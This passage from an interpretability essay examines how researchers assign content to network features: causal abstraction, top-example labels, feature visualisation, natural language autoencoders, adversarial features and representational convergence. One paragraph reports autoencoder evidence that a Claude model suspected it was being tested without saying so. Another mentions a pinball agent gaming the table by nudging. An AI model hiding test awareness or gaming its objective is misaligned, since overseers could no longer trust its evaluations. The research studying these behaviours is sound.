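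*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection, directed at causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher might propose that the network first detects whether a scene contains water and then answers "boat" if it does. She needs a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. She then takes a street scene, sets its water variable to the value from a harbour, translates the result into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network's answers match the algorithm's after many such swaps, she concludes that the network carries out the algorithm.

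Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they regard as reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be as complicated as necessary. Roughly, this is because a complicated map can work like a lookup table. In the water example, when a researcher sets water to "present", the map can return an activation that happens to make the network say "boat", even if the network has no separate state for water. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In experiments, such maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models could not do.

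The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a lookup table of this kind. But the justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which has exceptions. A linear map could therefore miss a real non-linear representation, while a more flexible map could find one that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity. Powerful probes raise a very similar problem, and measuring the map's description length might help here too.

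Their proof does little to weaken the best experiments. The France-to-China swap exchanges the amounts of two fixed directions in the same way for every question, which rules out a lookup table. Li and colleagues' original edits were more open to the objection because they relied on a non-linear probe, but Nanda and colleagues' linear version removed most of that worry. For networks with several sufficient pathways, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking further with more varied and targeted interventions, because explanations that agree about one swap may disagree about another.

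### Whether an effect amounts to use as a stand-in

Even a clean intervention shows only that a state is a cause. Ramsey's firing pin is also a cause, since holding it still would change what the gun does. For a state to serve as a stand-in, the rest of the system has to respond to it in ways that suit the thing it stands for. Testing this requires checking which answer an edit produces and whether different parts of the system respond appropriately to the same edit.

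The Othello network passes this test fairly well. Changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, because the rules concern rows that can cross the whole board. The later layers respond to the edited state much as a player would respond to an edited board. In Claude, a single substitution appropriately changes the different answers to questions about the capital, language and continent. A firing pin has no comparable range of appropriate effects. The overall success rate was low, at 76 of 192, so the claim is secure only for some concepts, mainly countries.

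A sceptic could answer that a sufficiently elaborate set of relays would also pass. The "ant" pattern might only trigger whatever usually follows the word "ant", including the number 6. This objection would be weak on an account like Shea's, since the pattern correlates with a topic and that correlation explains why the answers are right. It is stronger on Ramsey's account, because he would want the patterns to be arranged like the things they stand for. Interventions also don't fully settle what a pattern represents. Replacing "spider" with "ant" would have the same result whether the pattern is about the animal or its name, and the lens is biased towards names because it finds directions by the words they produce.

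The boat classifier could not pass such a test because it has only two outputs. Deleting the water direction can only make "boat" more or less likely, and deleting a direction for sails or smooth blue areas could have the same effect. We could show that a network treats a state as water only if the network had other outputs that depend on water, such as whether a car could drive across the scene.

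## Whether a feature can be wrong, and about what

Suppose a photograph shows a car parked on a blue tarpaulin, and the boat classifier's middle layer produces the activation (1.4, 0.7, 1.2). Its projection on the water direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.8, nearly as high as the harbour's 2.0. With the output weights (1, −1, 0), the score is 0.7, so the network outputs "boat".

The network's wrong answer doesn't show that the direction was wrong. If the direction represents water, it misrepresented the tarpaulin, and the later layers did what would have been appropriate had there been water. If it represents smooth blue areas, it was correct, and the mistake came afterwards, when the network treated a smooth blue area as a sign of a boat. Or it may represent nothing, in which case the researcher who called it "the water direction" was wrong to attribute content to it.

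### How the accounts decide the case

On an account based only on information, a feature represents the property that its activation tracks. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 photographs in a training set show water, which looks smooth and blue in 480 of them and brown or choppy in the other 20. Another 20 photographs show something smooth and blue that isn't water, such as a painted wall. If activation along the direction is high for exactly the 500 photographs with smooth blue areas, it carries 1 bit of information about smooth blue areas and about 0.76 bits about water. If the account picks the closest correlate, the direction represents smooth blue areas and was right about the tarpaulin.

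But the same rule brings back the problem of the frog and the pellet. The property of producing a projection above 1 correlates perfectly with the activation, so a direction with that content could never be wrong.

Harding's test for misrepresentation avoids this by starting from a property that the researcher names. The researcher would lower the tarpaulin's projection to 0.4, the value for the street scene. The activation becomes (0.56, 0.7, 0.08), the score falls to −0.14, and the network correctly answers "car". This doesn't prove that the direction had misrepresented the tarpaulin as water, because the direction may represent smooth blue areas. In that case, the edit replaced a correct state with an incorrect one, and the answer improved by luck. Harding's rule that the edit must leave other properties alone would help only if the researcher had separate probes for water and blueness,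 which would be hard to train because the training photographs rarely show one without the other.

On accounts based on training history, a direction's content depends on which correlation explains why training gave it its role, but these accounts disagree about this case. On a view like Neander's, which goes by what the state responds to, the content is smooth blue areas and there was no error. On Millikan's view, the content depends on what must be present for the activation to help the later layers do their task. Those layers label boats, and a high activation helped them only when there was a boat, so the direction seems to mean "boat". Responding to the tarpaulin is then an error, but so is responding to an empty harbour, and directions for sails and hulls would also mean "boat". Water is a more plausible content if the network combines this direction with others, such as one for hull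 shapes, because explaining the network's success would then require specifying what each direction contributes.

Training history also makes content depend on facts that can't be determined from the weights. Another network could reach the same weights by training on photographs of boats stored on blue tarpaulins. Its direction might then represent tarpaulins, although the two networks would respond identically to every photograph. Anyone who downloads a model without its training data couldn't tell what its directions represent.

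On accounts based on downstream use, a feature's content depends on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose the network also had to answer whether a car could drive across the ground in the picture. If the tarpaulin made it answer "no", and lowering the projection changed this to "yes", the later layers would be treating the tarpaulin as water, and the direction would have been wrong. If it answered "boat" but also "yes", it would be better to read the direction as representing smooth blue areas. This approach is the easiest to test because it needs only the network, but the content it assigns can be no more specific than the network's outputs. Deep mud would also stop a car, so these two outputs can't distinguish water from mud.

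### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a neuron or direction before settling whether it can be wrong, and about what. They most often label it, as they do dictionary entries, from the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can easily mistake a bad label for an error in the network's representation. For example, if a direction responds to smooth blue areas but is labeled "water", its response to a blue tarpaulin will look like a misrepresentation.

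Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much such labels depend on the dataset the examples come from. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and sorted them by the activation of individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, each of three datasets alone would have supported a different, confident label. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

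To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a randomly chosen direction, and 14% of randomly drawn sets. The annotated neurons averaged about 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

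The ten sentences furthest along any direction in the space of activations tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. This is largely because each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences tend to come from one corner of one region.

The tie between neurons and random directions is limited evidence about neurons in general, because the "neurons" here are the 768 entries of BERT's output vector, not the units inside an MLP, which have preferred axes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. For about 6% of neuron–word pairs, the trend went the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. If the two datasets were unrelated, the separate rates would predict about 3%. So some directions seem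 to have a meaning that holds across datasets, but the top ten sentences from one dataset won't identify them.

For the boat classifier, the top examples from a collection of holiday photographs would probably all show water. Those from a car dealer's photographs might show tarpaulins and polished blue floors. It would be better to look at both, and at photographs with moderate activations, since the strongest examples don't show where the response stops.

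### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation uses optimisation to generate an image that activates a chosen unit, rather than searching a dataset for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, the result often looks like noise to a person, so researchers add penalties that favour natural-looking pictures. These penalties can introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit.

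Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the pictures are thoroughly misleading. They began with two units of an image network, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture produced by the optimisation. In simplified form, the remaining three units compute

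B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During the optimisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation is a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

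Nobody expects training to produce this circuit by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary network, Inception-V1. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scaled this similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. They therefore reached the right output mostly through different units than the photographs did.

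Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation is not guaranteed, in general, to show how a unit responds to new images. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same synthetic picture of ripples and their minimum of 0 on the same grey square, but one has an activation of 9 for every lake and the other has an activation of 1. Their visualisations are identical, so they can't show which unit responds strongly to lakes. In the worst case, a person who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess 5 for every new photograph, even if she knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. Visualisations may still often be informative about real networks, because the proof only rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

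### Descriptions written by a language model

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English sentences, are a newer source of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a text z of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of

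|h − ĥ|²

so the verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text allows a better reconstruction, and the reconstructor learns to turn such texts back into activations.

Two untrained copies would produce nonsense, so before the main training, the researchers trained both on Claude's guesses about what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of passages Claude had read. They measured quality by the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and using the text reduces the error to 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

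The loss does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them separately. On five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain, scores improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The two copies might also have developed a private code in which words no longer had their usual meaning. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against such a code.

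The most informative tests edited the text description of an activation and fed the resulting change back into the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

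A second edit avoids that problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and when asked for an odd number it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number. The edit worked better than adding a random vector. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

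### False descriptions and false states

The descriptions make many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up from summer 2026, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too irregular to be used to check any single claim.

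The follow-up tested how far good reconstruction depends on the claims being true. It trained autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for one of them had Claude write deliberately false guesses for the first stage of training. Only 0.7% of that autoencoder's claims about the text were plausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from honest guesses. Even with honest guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

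Part of the reason seems to be that the false descriptions still quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word explained 67% of the variance, almost as much as the full version, so the rest of the text can be mostly irrelevant to the loss. The experiment used a small model with little training data, and Anthropic's larger autoencoder produces far more true claims. But it shows that a high reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true.

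When Claude ended every guess with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, training removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A falsehood that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training creates no pressure to remove it.

All these scores compare descriptions with the text, though ideally they would compare them with what the activation represents. Suppose a model reads about a lake and its activation represents the sea. A description that mentions the sea is then correct about the activation, even though it is false about the text. To score descriptions against the activation, researchers would already need to know what it represents.

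The clearest candidate for a misrepresentation comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never any other. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

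So the model probably had a state that tracked signs of a foreign speaker and affected its reply. If the state meant that the prompt came from another language, it was right in the faulty examples and wrong in the later conversations. But it might have meant only "answer in Russian", and an instruction can be unwise but not false. Other uses of the state would help to decide between these readings. If it also led the model to assume that the user lived in Russia, it would be hard to read as only an instruction.

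The descriptions of suspected testing raise the same difficulty, because nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that it suspected a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate in the expected direction. This supports using the rate to compare evaluations, but it doesn't establish that a particular sentence gives the content of a particular activation.

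### Useful features that people cannot see

The candidate contents so far have been things people have words for. Much of the evidence that networks also track other properties comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount to make a network answer wrongly. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda made an image network answer "gibbon" with more confidence than it had given "panda", although a person sees no difference between the two images.

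Many researchers regarded such failures as accidents of high-dimensional spaces or of limited data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the change to the input often alters something that does predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input. If the label y is +1 for boats and −1 for cars, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful when the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input.

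Suppose a faint texture scores +1 in every boat photograph and −1 in every car photograph. The average of y·f(x) is 1, so the feature is useful because it predicts the label perfectly. But if an invisible change to the pixels can shift the score by 3, the worst case is 1 − 3 = −2, and the feature is not robust because it then predicts the wrong label. Ordinary training optimizes only for prediction, so it does not favor the shape of a hull over this texture.

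To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features could help a network predict the labels. They chose a new category at random for each photograph, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that category, and relabelled the photograph to match. The new labels look wrong to a person, since a picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

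The new network reached good accuracy. The visible contents of the training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so a network that learned only from what people can see should have done no better than chance. In a second version, each category's label was always replaced with the same other label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. Learning from the visible contents would then have led to systematically wrong answers, but training on this set also worked.

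The altered pixels may well have reflected the tendencies of the classifier used to make them, but the test photographs were unaltered, so whatever the new network had learned must also occur in ordinary pictures. The experiment doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some from which a network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", because the change does not directly add or remove a feature of the data.

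The distinction matters for misrepresentation. If the change adds a texture that usually goes with cats, a unit that tracks the texture has responded correctly to something in the picture. If the change exploits a bug, it has pushed the activation across a badly placed boundary, and the picture may have no property that the unit represents correctly.

Shortcuts are a related problem, but people can usually see them once they know where to look. The copyright mark on the horse photographs is one example. Boge (2024) discusses another in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. A network scored better than people at a video game of pinball while hardly using the flippers. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly. A real machine would have ended the game after a few hard nudges. The Russian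 replies are a more recent case, because slight signs of a foreign speaker predicted the language of the answer well in the faulty examples.

A shortcut feature stops predicting the correct label when the setting changes, whereas a fragile texture may keep predicting it across ordinary photographs and fail only when someone deliberately alters the image. A unit that responds to a watermark detects the watermark correctly, and its response counts as an error only if an observer assumes that the unit represents horses.

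### No content, or no word for the content

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, separates two reasons why an internal state might match no human concept. It might fail to represent anything, or it might represent something that people can't access or understand. He lists adversarial examples under the first heading but notes that they may also involve useful patterns.

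Räz is sceptical about how well current methods identify even familiar concepts. A method that compares a unit with a fixed list of labels, as Bau and colleagues' did, will pick the best match on the list even if the right label is missing. Having people look at the pictures instead brings back the problem of the tarpaulin. Räz suggests that where we see an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Any finite set of examples fits many concepts, so the examples can't single one out. He recommends checking whether independent methods agree, and building artificial datasets with labels for the intermediate properties. For the boat classifier, such a dataset would include many examples of brown water and blue tarpaulins.

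Boge argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", meaning anything that plays the same causal role as a concept across some range of tasks but not all. In a network that generates pictures, switching off the units associated with trees made the trees disappear, so within that task the units did what a concept of a tree would do. Other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge thinks a system that connects beds with smudges as readily as with bedrooms has learned correlations among pixels, and that its patterns have no content.

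Boge finds it far-fetched to reply that the network has concepts alien to us, because tiny changes are enough to make the supposed concepts fail. If a little make-up got a wanted man past a policeman, we wouldn't conclude that the policeman had an exotic concept of the man.

That argument is reasonable for concepts, which Boge expects to be stable and to combine with one another, but it is weaker for content. The frog is also easy to fool, and its state connects with very little else, yet most accounts that give the state a content count its response to a pellet as an error because it has that content. Boge treats strange mistakes as evidence that nothing in the network has meaning, but if the network's states had no content, only its answer could be wrong. His evidence fits a network whose states are about pixel patterns as well as one whose states are about nothing.

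Boge discusses a 2020 paper on adversarial examples by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. Buckner divides features that predict well but make no sense to people into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. Boge accepts that such real patterns may exist and regards them as a problem for science, because a network could make excellent predictions from a property that no scientist has a concept for. In one of his examples, a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum had three units in its narrowest layer. One tracked the damping, another tracked the stiffness of the spring, and the third hardly responded. Researchers could recognise the two quantities only because physicists had already named them.

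The relabelled training set offers a practical first step in distinguishing content we can't name from no content at all. If a second network learns from the altered pictures and then succeeds on ordinary ones, the alterations carry a real property, whether or not anyone can describe it. If the network learns nothing, the test provides no such evidence. A real property is still only a candidate for content, because the network must also use the state that tracks it, and that state must be able to be wrong.

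The last condition is as hard to judge here as it was with the tarpaulin. If someone adds the faint boat texture to a photograph of a car, a direction that normally tracks the texture may become active. The direction is right if it represents the texture, which is there, but wrong if it represents boats. Inventing a word for the texture would not settle which of the two it represents.

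## Structural likeness between networks, and between a network and the world

Some philosophers think that a set of states in a brain or network represents a set of things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things. Similarly, a single dot on a street map could stand for any junction, but its position among the other dots and lines ties it to a particular one. On this view, a researcher who can't tell what one direction represents might learn more from how it relates to other directions than from the photographs that activate it.

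### Representing as a map does

Brains contain some literal maps. Poldrack points out that neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The hippocampal cells in Shea's example have no such layout, since adjacent cells need not respond to adjacent places. Instead, the pattern of which cells are active together matches the world.

The standard objection is that structural likeness is too easy to find. We can pair each pebble in a heap of 100 with a different junction in a town that has 100, and call two pebbles "linked" whenever a street joins their junctions. The heap then has exactly the structure of the town, but it obviously doesn't represent the town. The same method would work for the activations of any hidden layer that produced enough different ones.

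The usual reply is that likeness counts only if the system exploits it, which is the role of exploitable relations in Shea's account. Nobody could find their way with the pebbles, because they would have to consult the town to know which ones were linked, whereas a driver can see the links on a map. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models may be an example in a network. The later layers exploit the circle's shape if they find the day two days after Monday by turning the activation two steps round it, but not if they look up a separate answer for each pair of day and number. The edited Othello boards are better evidence of exploitation, because the network's predicted moves followed the altered arrangement of discs.

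This reply is convincing, but it makes structural representation harder to establish. Most of the recent evidence consists of comparisons between two structures, which can't show that anything exploits the likeness between them.

### Comparing tables of distances

Two networks may have different numbers of units, so their activations can't be compared directly, one by one. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs, measure how far apart the resulting activations are within each network, and compare the two sets of distances.

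Suppose three networks process photographs of a harbour, a lake and a street, in that order. Network A has one unit, with activations 0, 1 and 5. Network B has two units, with activations (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (6, 8). Network C has one unit, with activations 0, 5 and 1.

| Distance between | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour and lake | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Lake and street | 4 | 8 | 4 |
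| Harbour and street | 5 | 10 | 1 |

A and B have the same structure at different scales, while C puts the harbour next to the street. The most common score for such comparisons is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts by subtracting the average activation, which turns A's activations into −2, −1 and 3, and then multiplies every pair of them. (With several units, each entry is a sum of unit-by-unit products.) For A, this gives the table

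K_A = [[4, 2, −6], [2, 1, −3], [−6, −3, 9]]

The score multiplies two such tables entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the sizes of the tables:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 14 for A. B's table is four times A's, so their score is 784/(14 × 56) = 1. For A and C, the score is 4/(14 × 14), or about 0.02.

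A score is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If someone mixes up the photographs for one of two identical copies of A, the average score over all six possible orders is 0.5. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the general formula for the average under shuffling,

√(d_A d_B) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each network, chance gives about 0.10. With 200 in each, it gives about 0.20. Larger networks can therefore score higher without agreeing any better.

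Another common score counts shared neighbours instead of comparing distances. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest inputs in each network and calculates what fraction of them the networks share. With k = 1, A and B score 1, and A and C score 0. The score expected by chance for m inputs is k/(m − 1), whatever the size of the networks. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

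The choice of similarity measure is partly a matter of convention. Poldrack notes that there is no single correct similarity space for neural activity. Applying the same measure to both systems makes it possible to compare them, but it doesn't show that either system uses that measure.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that sufficiently capable networks recover the reality that produces them.

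Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did best on a range of new tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker models did. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared which pictures and which captions each model placed close together. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, although most of the vision models had never been trained on text. The highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

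They suggest several causes. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a good solution if one exists, and training may favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, which explains how pictures and text could lead to the same table. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. For such a network, the best possible similarity between a and b is, up to a constant,

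log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose boats occur in 10% of scenes, water occurs in 20%, and they occur together in 8%. If they were independent, they would occur together in 2%, so their similarity is log₂(8/2) = 2. If captions mention boats and water exactly as often as pictures show them, a network trained on captions will arrive at the same number.

The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one picture and one caption. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions increased agreement, as their explanation predicts.

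Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that matched image categories to words using only the similarities within each set, with no paired examples. The resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time on ten categories, against 10% for guessing. This is hard to explain unless the two sets of similarities share some structure, at least for broad categories.

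### What survives recalibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that network size itself raises similarity scores. Wider networks score higher by chance on measures like CKA. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

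To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, recalculated the best match each time, and took a score τ that the shuffled pairings rarely exceeded. The recalibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. If a small model scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.20, its recalibrated score is 0.125. If a larger one scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.32, its recalibrated score is about 0.118, and the apparent improvement has gone.

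Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

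The neighbours in these tests weren't always close matches. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car might include many other kinds of vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched much larger collections. For one pair of vision and language models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

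When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable, so pictures and text seem to share a coarse layout but differ in the detail. More detailed captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, the upward trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on the language benchmarks Huh and colleagues had used.

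Shi and colleagues argue that some of these conclusions go further than the measurements allow. The test becomes stricter when a collection grows but the number of neighbours stays fixed, so at least part of the fall reflects a change of scale. They also criticise the recalibration of CKA, because when researchers recalibrate the best match over all layers, the layer with the most effective dimensions can set the chance level even if the best match occurs elsewhere. In the LLaMA-1 family, this turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and score into −0.85. With layers fixed in advance, the recalibrated trend for language models kept its original direction. Agreement on distances across the whole layer therefore remains an open question.

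*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on a larger scale by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models they studied, so the measure mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

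The best-supported claim is that vision and language models agree on broad categories more often than by chance, and that the agreement was greater in the more capable models of 2024. No one knows whether it would ever become complete.

### Good performance without good structure

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can perform well without having a well-organised interior, although the connection Huh and colleagues draw between convergence and competence may suggest otherwise. The paper studies small networks that each draw one image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network over every pixel produces the whole image, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows what that unit does for every possible input.

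Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw exactly the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary experiment that produced images, and they made the other with ordinary training. The evolved network was fairly orderly inside, but the trained one had what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts do work that one part could do. For example, a fractured network might draw each side of the skull separately, where an orderly one could use one unit to make it symmetrical. "Entangled" means that changing one aspect of the image disturbs unrelated aspects. In the orderly networks, varying individual weights was much more likely to change one meaningful aspect of the image at a time.

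The example of the invertible matrix A showed that networks with identical outputs can in principle differ internally, and the two skull networks actually do. As Kumar and colleagues accept, the skull networks are weaker evidence about large models because each had to produce only one image. Huh and colleagues would expect such differences, since their argument applies only to systems trained to do many tasks well.

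In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues test for structure by studying how a network learns from new data instead of looking inside it. They repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed theory of the world, and examine how it extends each pattern to new cases. A model that had learned the theory should tend to extend the patterns in ways consistent with it. Models trained on planets' paths predicted orbits well but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when adapted to related physics problems.

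Predicting orbits accurately therefore doesn't require an internal structure that matches the forces involved. The models may have had the right structure and the additional training may have failed to use it, but a structure that doesn't help with closely related problems is of little use as a map. The result is about models trained on orbits, so it doesn't show that a large language model trained on physics textbooks lacks the law.

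Similarity scores can also hide differences in what networks compute. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues reported that networks trained to compute several properties of their inputs represented the simpler ones more strongly, even after learning all of them equally well. This matters because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose two networks both measure water along a direction with a variance of 9. Each also measures a more complex property along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 1, but the complex properties are unrelated to each other and to water. Their CKA score is

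(9 × 9)/(9² + 1²) = 81/82

or about 0.99, although half of what they measure has nothing in common. If water had a variance of 1 too, the score would be 0.5. A high score can therefore mean that two networks share an easily computed property, and a difference that is crucial to their answers may hardly affect it.

### What agreement would show about content

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Landau and Keren go further and argue that no amount of agreement between networks would determine what their states represent. If two boat classifiers responded to the blue tarpaulin in the same way, it would still be unclear whether they represented it as water or as something smooth and blue. Landau and Keren recommend asking what the shared states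 do in particular tasks, which would mean combining these comparisons with interventions.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure, but they distinguish this from whether it is accurate and whether it captures the fundamental nature of reality. In their example, the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are likewise close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, this shared structure comes from what people write and draw.

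That suggests networks may instead converge because their data and methods are similar. Photographers and writers pay attention to many of the same things, and Huh and colleagues mention that researchers share habits and hardware. The world still shapes the data to some extent, since boats and water appear together in photographs and captions partly because they are together in harbours. But a network could learn the structure of human descriptions, including mistakes that most people make, without matching the things described any better.

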